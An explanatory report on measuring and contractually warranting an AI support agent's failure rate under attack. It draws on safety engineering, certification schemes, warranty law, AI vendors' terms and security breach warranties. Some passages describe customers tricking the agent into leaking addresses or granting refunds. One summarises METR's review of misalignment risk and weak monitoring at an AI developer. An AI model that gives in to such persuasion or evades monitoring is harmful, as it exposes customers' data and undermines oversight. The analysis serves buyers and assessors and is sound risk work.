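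Advanced AI models have no accepted list of such practices. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of these models have no counterpart to DO-178C and must decide for themselves how much safety work is enough. Traditional safety engineering also relies on predictable behaviour, a well-defined setting and a person who can take over, and Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that AI systems undermine all three. The vendor's agent has a narrower job than the self-driving cars they had in mind, and the buyer's staff could approve large refunds, so the parties have some control over the setting and over whether a person can take over.

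### What 270 million driverless miles show

Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems with enough real use to compare with a statistical requirement. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) derives the requirement of 275 million miles without a death from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

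The robotaxi company Waymo has now come close to that distance. *Fortune* reported (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's 270 million miles are much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Injury crashes are far more common, so a large difference in their rate is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference still depends on whether Waymo chose a fair comparison.

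Waymo's record over 270 million miles is also not a test of today's software everywhere, because it averages several years of changing software and can hide poor performance in unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

The vendor could likewise draw evidence from real use, which includes the situations customers create, in the right proportions. If a careful reviewer read 3,000 conversations chosen at random from the agent's past year and found no failures, the 95% upper bound on that year's failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000. Grouping wouldn't affect this bound, because each conversation is a random draw from the whole year. This would be considerably better evidence than the 5,000 simulated attacks, although it wouldn't measure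 the risk from attackers who arrive next year. It would also depend on the reviewer recognising failures, which are harder to notice than car crashes.

### Security certificates without a rate

The Common Criteria, the best-known international scheme for certifying the security of products, grades them by the attacker they can withstand. Evaluators try to break the product, then score each successful attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, with harder attacks scoring higher. Under the scheme's general scoring table, a product with an exploitable attack that scores below 10 earns no resistance rating. To be rated resistant to attackers with "high" potential, it must have no exploitable attack that scores below 25.

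Suppose a skilled customer tries for a few days and finds a prompt that extracts addresses. The attack might score 3 points for skill, 1 for time, 1 for access and none for knowledge or equipment, a total of 5. An agent with that weakness would get no rating, however rarely the prompt appeared among the vendor's random variants. This method comes close to the promise about attacker effort that a safe rating suggests, and it relies on the evaluators' skill rather than the number of tests.

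Many software buyers ask instead for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, such as who can access customer data and how staff respond to incidents. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. As with AIUC-1, the company has a lot of influence over which system the auditor examines. The vendor could get a clean report even if its agent gave out addresses every day, as long as the controls in the report worked as described.

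*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) implies a further weakness in certificates based on controls. A successful attack can refute the claim that a system is secure, but no observation can establish that it is. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a particular control is necessary, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure. Lists of required controls tend to grow as a result, since experience can show that a list is too short but not that an item is unnecessary.

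The vendor's promise is easier to test than most security claims. Enough failures in a year would show that "at most 1 in 1,000" was false, and few enough would show that it was true for that year.

### Biometrics, where limits on attack success exist

The strongest evidence that certifiers can set numerical limits on successful attacks comes from fingerprint and face recognition. Presentation attacks try to fool these systems with fakes, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a fingerprint moulded in silicone. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test systems against them. Testers report results separately for each kind of fake, so good results against photographs can't hide bad ones against masks.

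Certification schemes that use the standard's methods set a pass mark, though the standard does not. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, applies a limit to each kind of fake it tests. Google's rules for Android phones divide biometric sensors into classes. The basic limit on the share of fakes accepted is 7% for Class 3, the strongest, and 20% for Class 2. The limit is looser for fakes that are harder to make.

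Android also limits accidental matches, allowing a sensor to accept a random stranger's finger or face at most 1 time in 50,000. The 7% limit for deliberate attacks on the same sensor is 3,500 times higher. The AI vendor's promise combines these two quantities, which Android limits separately.

A 7% limit is easier to accept for a phone's biometric lock than for a chatbot. At that rate, if attempts were independent, someone with a good fake would have a 30% chance of unlocking the phone within five tries. But the attacker needs the owner's phone as well as a copy of the owner's finger or face, and the phone requires a PIN after a few failures. Making a fake for one owner also doesn't help against the next, whereas anyone can reuse a working chatbot prompt.

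Testing is also easier because new materials for fakes appear fairly slowly and it is clear whether a phone unlocked. The loose limits also require few tests. By the formula for clean results, 42 independent attempts without a success support a limit of 7% at 95% confidence, and 14 support a limit of 20%.

The vendor's results fit this kind of claim much better than the one it made. In each scenario, none of the 100 variants succeeded. If those variants are a random sample of the ways to word that scenario, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 3%. For 95% confidence about all 50 scenarios at once, the bound for each rises to 6.7%. The vendor could claim that "none of these 50 listed attacks succeeds more than 7% of the time". This is much weaker than 1 in 1,000, but the evidence supports it without any assumption about how similar the variants are to one another. The buyer would then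 have to judge whether the list covers the attacks that matter, and update it much more often than a list of fake fingers.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, so that an assessor can question each step. Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires a safety case's argument to be logically valid and has reviewers search for "defeaters", or reasons a step might be wrong.

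Barrett and colleagues used the method on part of an argument that a model could not give attackers useful help with hacking. They calculated that each of the seven parts required 99.3% confidence, whether they added the doubts about the parts or multiplied the probabilities that the parts were correct. They thought this level of confidence would be very hard to reach for judgements about future events.

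To estimate the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues had several language models act as a panel of experts, giving estimates and then revising them. Other people can rerun such a panel, which is an advantage over a private judgement. However, models that make similar errors can agree and still be wrong, as the near-identical votes of AI judges show. Barrett and colleagues concluded that confidence was difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so could improve a safety case by exposing its weak steps.

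They also describe how every vendor must choose between making a stronger claim and having more confidence in it. A developer can claim that "this system poses no cyber risk" with little confidence, or make a weaker claim that states a probability of harm, with more confidence. The vendor here chose a fairly strong claim. It could regain some confidence by weakening the promise to 1 in 100, or by keeping 1 in 1,000 and covering only disclosures that the account check prevents.

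A reassuring conclusion can rest on weak evidence. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (their pursuing aims that nobody intended) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

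METR agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of their safeguards and training. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, even if every test result stays the same. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A buyer who relies on a vendor's published safety case can't check it against such examples unless the contract provides access to them.

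## Writing the rate into a contract

If the failure rate on the vendor's sales page turns out to be false, the buyer's chances of compensation depend on whether that statement became part of the contract and how far the contract's other terms limit the vendor's liability.

### How a number becomes a warranty

Most American sales law comes from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted with small changes. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by making any "affirmation of fact or promise" about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain" (New York State Senate, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, 2014). The seller need not intend to give a warranty, but merely giving an opinion or praising the goods does not create one.

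A statement that an agent fails in "at most 1 in 1,000 conversations" is much more likely to be a warranty than a statement that it has "industry-leading security", which is praise. Somebody could count the failures and find that the stated rate is false. If the rate turns out to be 1 in 200, the vendor has broken the warranty, even if it sincerely believed that 100 variants of one scenario were as good as 100 separate tests.

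The vendor can narrow the warranty by rewording it. "None of 5,000 simulated attacks succeeded in our October test" is also a statement of fact, but it covers only the October test. "We estimate a failure rate below 1 in 1,000" is harder to classify. A court would probably consider whether the buyer could have checked the estimate.

### Disclaimers and limited remedies

A seller can try to take back part of a warranty in two ways, which *Sales and Leases*, a legal text, warns against confusing. A disclaimer, such as "as is", reduces what the seller has promised, so there may be no breach. A limitation of remedy, such as a liability cap, restricts what the buyer gets if the seller breaks its promise.

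Section 2-316 makes it easy to disclaim implied warranties, which the law adds to a sale automatically, such as the warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. The words "as is" are usually enough. Express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a disclaimer can't reasonably be read as consistent with an express promise, the disclaimer fails, so a vendor that promises a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on page 3 of the contract can't cancel that promise with "as is" on page 12.

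However, this protection may not help if the number appears only on the sales page. Business contracts usually state that they are the entire agreement, and courts generally won't let a party use earlier statements to contradict a final written contract. Fraud is an exception, but it is hard to prove. A buyer who cares about the number should get it into the signed contract.

If the vendor breaks an express warranty, the buyer can ordinarily claim the difference between the value of the agent as promised and as delivered, plus consequential losses such as lost business. Section 2-719 lets the parties replace this with a narrower remedy, such as repair or a refund. But the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-719* restores the ordinary remedies if circumstances cause the limited one "to fail of its essential purpose". Suppose the vendor's only duty is to fix the agent.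 The vendor patches every trick attackers find, but they keep finding new ones, and after six months the agent still gives out addresses. The buyer would have a good argument that the remedy had failed.

It is less clear whether a separate exclusion of consequential losses would also become unenforceable. The section allows such exclusions unless they are unconscionable, which they rarely are between businesses. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* describes the law as unsettled and cites *Caudill Seed v. Prophet 21*, a Pennsylvania software case from 2000 in which the exclusion failed along with the remedy. Masuda Funai's *Are Remedies Limitations Enforceable When a Limited Remedy Fails* discusses *Sanchelima v. Walker Stainless*, a 2019 federal appeal in which a distributor recovered lost profits that its contract had excluded. The Kansas Office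 of Revisor of Statutes says in its notes on the section that Kansas courts had not decided the point.

These rules apply to goods, and the vendor's agent may not qualify. According to FindLaw, the UCC applies to most commercial software licences. Courts reached that position when software came on disks, which are movable objects. A buyer of a hosted agent receives no copy of the software, and many courts would treat the contract as one for services. The common law governs those contracts, and it also enforces specific promises. The classification therefore matters less for the promised rate of 1 in 1,000 than for the implied warranties and the rule that revives ordinary remedies. The parties can avoid most of the dispute by writing out the promise and the remedy in full.

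### English law

An English court would also hold the vendor to the rate if the rate is a term of the contract. If the rate is only a statement that persuaded the buyer to sign, the buyer can claim for misrepresentation, which requires a false statement of fact. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the vendor is not liable for damages if it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the contract was signed. A vendor whose statistician had warned it about the clustered variants would struggle to prove that.

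A vendor could object that a failure rate for next year is a forecast and not a fact, but it might still be liable for calculating the rate badly, even if it never promised the rate itself. *Esso v Mardon* (1976) supports this by analogy. Esso had told a prospective tenant that a petrol station would sell about 200,000 gallons a year, and the station sold far fewer. The Court of Appeal held that Esso had not guaranteed that figure, but that it had promised to prepare the forecast with reasonable care and had failed to do so.

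The larger difference from American law concerns exclusions. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't rely on a cap in its standard terms unless the cap was reasonable when the parties signed. If the cap is a fixed sum, the court must consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. Exclusions of liability for misrepresentation must meet the same test. But the Act doesn't cover every contract with a British customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for instance, put its UK customers under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin.

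### What AI developers promise in their standard terms

The vendor would like a matching promise from the developer of its underlying model, but the standard terms don't contain one. Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must decide for themselves whether the outputs suit their use, including whether a person should review them, and must tell their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

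OpenAI promises slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" to their documentation, which could be a valuable promise if the documentation contained a failure rate. Apart from this warranty, the services come "as is", and the customer is solely responsible for evaluating the output. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers responsible for supervising OpenAI's own personal agents and for the actions those agents take on their behalf.

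The liability caps are also similar. Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. The cap applies even if a remedy fails of its essential purpose, which looks like an attempt to avoid the dispute under section 2-719. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also has a 12-month cap, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *OpenAI Business Terms* that the 2026 version keeps the cap, and describes a similar limit at Google Cloud.

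Suppose the buyer pays the vendor $600,000 a year, and the vendor pays $150,000 of that to the model's developer. The developer replaces the model, and the agent starts failing in 1 conversation in 100. At $100 for each failure above the limit, the vendor owes the buyer $900,000. The vendor could recover at most $150,000 from the developer, and probably nothing, because the developer never promised a failure rate. The vendor may even owe the developer money, because under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, the customer has to cover third-party claims that arise from the applications it builds.

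The vendor may not hear about the change in time either. OpenAI agrees to notify customers if an update materially reduces the functionality of its services, and customers then have five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that makes a model more useful but also easier to trick might not count as a reduction.

These are standard terms, and a large customer can presumably negotiate better ones, though outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens. Both companies also require arbitration, which is usually private, so disputes will produce few public rulings on what these terms mean.

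### Uptime and copyright

AI providers do warrant one rate, uptime. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* promises 99.5% monthly uptime for most models and 95% for some. If uptime falls below 99.5%, the customer gets a credit of 10% of that month's bill for the service, rising to 50% if it falls below 95%. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, credits start when uptime falls below 99.9%. Under both agreements, credits are normally the customer's only remedy, and the customer has to claim them and supply its own logs.

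The contracts define downtime more narrowly than a reader might expect from the percentages. Google Cloud counts a request as failed only if it returns a server error code, and counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. A service that failed steadily on 4% of requests all month would therefore have 100% uptime. AWS excludes downtime caused by software that makes a model crash repeatedly. Redress Compliance (2026), a software contract consultancy, points out that Microsoft's agreement for its Azure OpenAI service measures only whether the service answered. All three providers would count a request as successful even if the vendor's agent gave a stranger someone else's address.

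Even speed is harder to promise than uptime. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, some enterprise customers can get credits if older models respond too slowly in that mode, but OpenAI makes no such commitment for GPT-6 Astra.

Uptime is easy to warrant because a computer can recognise an error code without human judgement, and the error appears in both sides' logs. Requests are so frequent that a month's figure has little sampling error. The provider can improve the figure by adding servers, and can use its own records to predict future uptime. None of this holds for attack resistance, where failures are rare, a person may have to decide whether one occurred, and the vendor can learn little about next year's attackers from its own history.

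Attackers can also cause downtime by flooding a service with traffic. Google Cloud's uptime agreement excludes errors caused by abuse or by factors outside its reasonable control. The agreement still covers ordinary breakdowns, which are most of what customers worry about, but the same exclusions would remove nearly all the coverage from a warranty against attacks.

Developers also accept the large risk of infringement claims without stating any failure rate. Anthropic and OpenAI will defend paying business customers against claims that the models' outputs infringe intellectual property, and neither company's liability cap applies to this promise. Google Cloud offers separate indemnities for its training data and for generated output. The developer is the natural party to bear this risk because it chose the training data and the customer can't inspect it. A claim is also easy to recognise,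 because a third party has to bring it, and the developer then runs the defence.

These indemnities have limits that would matter for an agent. OpenAI's does not apply if the customer switched off a relevant safety feature or combined the output with other companies' products. Anthropic has a similar exclusion for combinations, and an agent that connects a model to a company's order database is such a combination. Neither indemnity covers the customer whose address leaked, unless the leak infringed intellectual property.

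### Caps after a software failure

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update to its Falcon software, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, put its losses at about $500 million and sued. The Australian broadcaster 2LT reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to find the case weak or cap damages at a few million dollars.

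In May 2025 a Georgia state judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let most of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike proceed, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The most important claim is gross negligence, because Georgia courts generally won't let a contract shield a party from it. The ruling, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's president had also said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong".

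At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so Delta has not won anything yet. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* adds that the judge dismissed the part of the fraud claim about statements made before the two companies signed their agreement in June 2022, and that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. There appears to be no later ruling on whether the cap applies, so the case does not yet show that a customer can recover more than a cap allows.

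English courts have enforced some caps on liability and rejected others. In *St Albans v ICL*, a local council lost about £1.3 million because an error in ICL's software overstated its population, leading it to set a local tax too low. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. In 1996 the Court of Appeal upheld ICL's liability but reduced the damages. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a cap at the contract price because two experienced companies had negotiated it. Dishonesty removes a cap's protection. In 2010 a judge found that the technology company EDS had lied to the broadcaster BSkyB about its analysis of how long a project would take. A £30 million cap therefore did not apply, and EDS's new owner settled for £318 million.

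For the AI vendor, the main lesson is to repeat its tests when it moves the agent to a new model, which would cost little compared with losing the liability cap. If it repeated none of them and the new model gave out addresses freely, its position would look a lot like the one Delta alleges.

### Four ways to promise 1 in 1,000

The vendor can write a failure rate for the agent into the contract in at least four ways, which divide the risk very differently. Sampling error here means the difference between the agent's underlying failure rate and the rate observed in a test or a year of use.

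| Promise | What counts as breach | Who bears sampling error | Who bears new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | An underlying rate above the limit, which nobody can observe directly | Mostly the buyer, who has to prove it | The buyer, unless the promise covers the future |
| The agent passed a named test | A false account of the test or its result | The buyer | The buyer |
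| The observed rate will stay within 1 in 1,000 | More failures in the year than the limit allows | The vendor | The vendor |
| The vendor pays for each failure above 1 in 1,000 | Not paying | The vendor, in small steps | The vendor, up to the cap |

The vendor could warrant the agent's **true failure rate**, which is what the sales page seems to promise, but this is the hardest warranty to enforce. Suppose the buyer counts 1,030 failures in a million conversations. The vendor can reply that an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would do at least this badly about one time in six, even if conversations fail independently. The parties then need experts to argue about a rate that neither can observe directly. Under the UCC, a warranty normally concerns the goods at delivery, so the vendor could also argue that the rate was fine at delivery in January and that the buyer bears the risk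 of a trick invented in March.

The vendor's evidence fully supports a promise about the results of a named test, and the buyer can check it by reading the test records. The promise has some value because it stops the vendor from inventing results or hiding failed runs. But the agent could fail 50,000 times in the following year without the vendor breaching the contract.

A promise that the agent *will* pass whenever the buyer repeats the test is much stronger, and vendors should be careful about making it. An agent that fails against 1 attack in 5,000 has only a 37% chance of withstanding 5,000 independent attacks, even though its failure rate is one-fifth of the promised rate.

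If the contract limits the **observed rate**, the two sides argue about a count of failures. At a million conversations a year, chance matters little. An agent with a true rate of 0.95 in 1,000 would exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000 about one year in 20. Chance matters more for a buyer with 1,000 conversations a year, because the limit then allows only one failure. An agent with half the promised failure rate would still exceed it 9% of the time, so the parties may want a statistical test before they call a result a breach. These figures assume that failures are independent, and attacks make the count more erratic. The 5,000 failures from the earlier forum post would be enough to put the vendor in breach.

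The count includes only failures that somebody finds. The buyer bears the rest, so this promise is worth little without good logs and review.

**Payment for each excess failure.** This works more like a price adjustment than a warranty. At $100 each, 1,030 failures cost the vendor $3,000, and neither side has to prove whether the extra 30 were bad luck. The failures resulting from the forum post cost it $400,000. The sum should be a reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss, because American courts may refuse to enforce a payment for breach that amounts to a penalty. English courts may refuse if the payment is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest.

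The payment for each failure should also not be too generous. A buyer that receives $100 for a failure that costs it $20 has little reason to block an attacker quickly and some reason to argue that borderline conversations are failures.

The vendor's test results support only the promise about a named test. If the vendor agrees to either of the last two forms, it takes a commercial risk that its tests don't measure. This can be sensible if the vendor understands the risk and can afford the loss.

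### A model clause

The clause below combines a named test, payment for excess failures and the account check. It uses the earlier definitions of failure, major failure, conversation, operating conditions and reviewer. The figures are illustrative and assume the buyer pays $600,000 a year. A lawyer would need to adapt the clause to the law that governs the contract.

1. **Test.** The vendor ran the attached test on the scheduled version of the agent, and none of the 5,000 attacks succeeded. The attachment lists every other version that the vendor tested and every run, including failed ones.
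2. **Account check.** The agent cannot retrieve the records of any account other than the one that is logged in.
3. **Rate.** In each contract year, at most 1 in 1,000 conversations under the operating conditions will end in a failure. New methods of attack are not an excuse.
4. **Payment.** The vendor will pay the buyer $100 for each failure above that limit, within 30 days of the reviewer's annual count. If failures exceed 5,000, the buyer may also end the contract and recover any fees it paid in advance. These are the buyer's only remedies for a breach of item 3.
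5. **Other losses.** If item 1 or 2 is untrue, or a major failure occurs, the buyer may claim its actual losses, including the cost of notifying customers and reasonable legal fees. It may not recover the same loss twice.
6. **Caps.** The vendor will pay at most $600,000 a year under item 4 and $3 million a year under item 5. Neither cap applies to fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.
7. **Buyer's duties.** The buyer will keep the agent within the operating conditions and report a suspected failure within five working days. If the vendor asks it to switch off a function because of an attack and it does not do so within 24 hours, later failures from that attack do not count.
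8. **Audit.** Both parties will keep conversation records for two years. The buyer may inspect the test records, and twice a year it may have testers of its choice attack a copy of the agent that holds no real customer data. Those attacks do not count towards the rate.
9. **Model changes.** If the underlying model changes, items 3 and 4 stop applying to new conversations until the vendor has repeated the test and given the buyer the results. During that time the buyer may switch the agent off and pay nothing, or keep using it at half price. If the vendor has not restored the promise within 30 days, or suspends it for more than 60 days in a year, the buyer may leave and recover any fees it paid in advance. Items 1, 2 and 5 continue to apply, with item 1 covering only the version it describes.
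10. **Priority.** These promises override any "as is" wording or lower cap elsewhere in the contract.

The parties would probably argue most about the suspension. Without it, the vendor guarantees a model that another company can replace at any time. The suspension needs the half price and the 60-day limit because the vendor could otherwise avoid the guarantee by upgrading repeatedly. Even with those terms, the buyer is less protected just after a change, when the agent is least familiar. A cautious buyer would switch the agent off or limit it to simple questions until the new results arrive.

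Payments reach the cap under item 4 at 7,000 failures. Beyond that point, the vendor pays nothing more for ordinary failures, so the payments no longer give it a reason to stop an attack that is getting worse. The vendor also pays the same amount for a bad agent as for a terrible one once both have passed the cap. A higher cap would fix both problems, but the vendor would then need a large reserve or an insurer.

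## Learning from the breach warranties that security vendors have sold

Since 2014, security companies have offered to pay customers when an attack gets past their products. These breach warranties are the nearest commercial precedent for the AI vendor's promise. Advertised limits have risen from $250,000 to $10 million, but there is very little public evidence that anyone has collected on a warranty.

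### From a refund to $10 million

Jeremiah Grossman (not the economist who studied warranties) founded WhiteHat Security, a security auditing company. He told Dark Reading that competitors could make any claim he made about his product, truthfully or not. In 2014 he announced that if attackers hacked a customer, WhiteHat would refund the customer's fees and pay the first $250,000 of the customer's breach costs. The company doubled the limit to $500,000 the next year. Grossman then joined SentinelOne, which protects computers against malicious software, and in 2016 SentinelOne offered a $1 million warranty.

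WhiteHat's offer may not have been the first. In July 2014, KnowBe4, which trains staff to recognise attacks, was already offering to pay the ransom if a trained customer was hit by ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays (KnowBe4, 2014).

In 2023 Woods listed 14 vendors that offered breach warranties, with limits of up to $5 million. A year later Woods and Wolff, in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, counted 21 vendors, two of which, Dell and Rubrik, advertised limits of $10 million. Woods found no security warranties on software outside the security industry.

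Most customers can't get the advertised sum. The table takes its terms from Woods and Wolff's collection, a CrowdStrike (2021) contract, and a column on the storage company Scality, longform.social's *Storage vendor offers a real guarantee* (2026).

| Vendor | Advertised limit | What a smaller customer could get |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrik (2021 offer) | $5 million, for storing 5 petabytes | $250,000 for storing 500 terabytes or less |
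| SentinelOne | $1 million | $1,000 per infected machine, so $200,000 if 200 are infected |
| CrowdStrike | $1 million, for more than 10,000 devices | $100,000 for fewer than 5,000 devices |
| Scality | $100,000 | Nothing with a licence below 50 terabytes |

### What the contracts leave out

Woods and Moore read the terms of 15 warranties in 2020. Ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product. Of the five that paid for the consequences of an attack, four covered the customer's own costs, such as hiring investigators and notifying people whose data had leaked, and one covered only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties.

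Most warranties also required the customer to meet conditions such as "proper maintenance and operation" without defining them, which gives a vendor an easy reason to refuse a claim. Some exclusions were precise. A company that reviewed source code paid only for attacks that used known vulnerabilities, and its definition included a list of 122. That is reasonable, since a reviewer can't look for a flaw nobody has discovered. A monitoring company's decision to cover only attacks by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled and patient groups) is harder to defend, because cruder attacks are presumably easier to detect.

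When CrowdStrike launched its warranty in 2018, its chief executive, George Kurtz, promised "no hidden caveats". The 2021 contract lists nine kinds of unauthorised access that do not count as a security incident, including access from a part of the customer's network that CrowdStrike does not protect. The customer must report an incident within three days of discovering it and get written approval before spending money it wants to reclaim. If CrowdStrike's insurer refuses to cover a claim, CrowdStrike owes the customer nothing, even though the customer is not a party to the insurance policy.

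Under another of the nine exclusions, CrowdStrike does not pay if someone reads or deletes data through a legitimate application using authorised credentials. The same exclusion would defeat the purpose of a warranty on an AI agent. When a customer tricks the agent into revealing an address, the agent looks it up through its normal connection to the order database, with its own valid login, so the warranty would not pay.

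Improper refunds also resemble a loss that existing warranties exclude. Arctic Wolf and ESET both cover takeovers of business email accounts, but not if the attacker uses social engineering (deceiving people) to obtain a transfer of funds. A customer who talks the agent into an undeserved refund does much the same to a machine. Existing warranties therefore exclude both kinds of failure covered by the AI vendor's promise. Those exclusions make some sense for a product that detects malicious software, but a large part of the AI vendor's promise is that the agent will resist persuasion, so a warranty with the same exclusions would be nearly worthless.

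Scality's guarantee, from March 2026, pays if an outside attacker destroys or encrypts protected data, but not if the attacker steals it. Its marketing chief, Paul Speciale, explained that the company can audit a deletion but not a theft. An AI vendor can audit its agent more easily because the conversation record contains whatever the agent tells a customer, although somebody still has to find it. Scality also requires the destruction or encryption to be the attack's "direct and sole consequence". This could exclude a lot of modern ransomware attacks, which, as KnowBe4 (2021) noted, often steal data as well as encrypting it.

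A warranty can leave the customer with fewer rights than before. Cohesity (2024), a backup company, warns that many warranties are the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" and so limit what the vendor could otherwise owe. Speciale answered that Scality's standard terms already disclaimed liability for data loss and capped other liability at the customer's fees, so the $100,000 was an improvement. Whether he is right about a given customer depends on how a court would have treated those standard terms. The model clause for the AI agent involves a similar trade for failures above the limit.

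### When a warranty reveals quality

Akerlof's argument that guarantees can help good sellers stand out has a formal version for security products. Woods and Simpson (2018), in *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products*, modelled a vendor whose profit on a sale is

P − pLs − c − z,

where P is the price, p is the chance of a successful attack on the customer, L is the resulting loss, s is the share of the loss that the vendor reimburses, z is its spending on security and c is its other costs. Spending more on security lowers p, but the customer can't see z.

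Without a warranty, s is zero, so spending on security only reduces the vendor's profit. With a warranty, the vendor gains from any dollar of security spending that saves more than a dollar in expected reimbursements.

The customer can also use the price to estimate its expected loss, pL. A risk-neutral vendor won't sell for less than it expects to reimburse, so pL is at most P/s, the price divided by the share of losses the vendor covers. If a product costs $50,000 and the vendor covers half of all losses, the expected loss is no more than $100,000. The price of extra coverage gives a more exact estimate. If the vendor charges another $10,000 to raise its share from 50% to 60%, it evidently expects a loss of $100,000. Two further inferences, about how much the vendor has invested, require the customer to know how well security spending works, which it usually doesn't.

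The buyer of the AI agent could try the second method by asking for one quote with a payment of $100 per excess failure and another with $200. If the second quote is $30,000 higher, the vendor may expect about 300 excess failures a year. It might also be charging for uncertainty, so 300 is only a rough guide. CrowdStrike's customers can't do this, because the company includes the warranty at no extra charge and offers it on a "take it or leave it" basis to match its own insurance.

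Narrow terms make a warranty a weaker signal of the vendor's quality. Suppose a good vendor's customers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million breach in a year, and a bad vendor's customers have a 5% chance. Full cover costs the good vendor an average of $10,000 per customer per year and the bad one $50,000, a difference that would show up in the price. Now suppose the warranty excludes 49 breaches in 50 and pays at most $100,000. It then costs the good vendor $20 and the bad one $100. Both can afford to offer it, so customers can learn almost nothing about a vendor's quality from the offer.

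An offer from Cohesity shows how little such a promise can be worth. The company announced that it would double the payout of any published competing warranty on equivalent terms, and in the same announcement called these warranties "intentionally designed to never pay out". Cohesity was disparaging its competitors' offers, but a company that believes this description would expect doubling a competitor's limit to cost it nothing.

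### Do better products carry warranties?

Woods tested the theory on 13,600 buyer ratings of 31 products that protect computers and other devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, and the other 26 averaged 4.46. The difference is statistically significant on a test that treats the ratings as independent, but ratings of the same product reflect the same strengths and faults, much as 100 variants of one attack scenario do. The data are closer to a comparison of five products with 26, which is far weaker evidence.

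Because ratings also reflect customer service, a well-run company might have high ratings and a warranty without its product being any harder to break.

### Four years without a payout

Payouts would be better evidence, but Woods and Wolff found no data on them. Warranty providers, unlike insurers, don't have to report their claims to regulators. Most of what is known comes from vendors boasting that they have paid nothing. According to Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties*, Kurtz announced in 2022 that CrowdStrike had paid no claims in the four years since it launched its warranty. A salesperson at another vendor's conference stand proudly told Woods or Wolff much the same.

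One explanation is that the products worked. Coalition prefers the other explanation, that the terms are too narrow for anyone to qualify. It points out that CrowdStrike's warranty probably doesn't cover email and payment fraud, which cause many of the losses that insurers see. It also mentions customers whose warranty claims vendors had rejected, but gives no numbers.

Woods, whose studies supply much of the evidence on these warranties, works as a researcher for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and so benefits if businesses think warranties are worthless. Coalition has also been CrowdStrike's partner since 2022 and offers CrowdStrike's software to its policyholders, so it presumably thinks well of the product, even if it doesn't think well of the warranty.

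Both explanations are probably partly true. Coalition reports that 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, 100 large customers would make about 26 claims in four years, so a big vendor's customers must have had many incidents of some kind. Woods and Wolff also thought it implausible that none of the salesperson's customers had suffered one. But many of those incidents would have been frauds that the product was never meant to stop.

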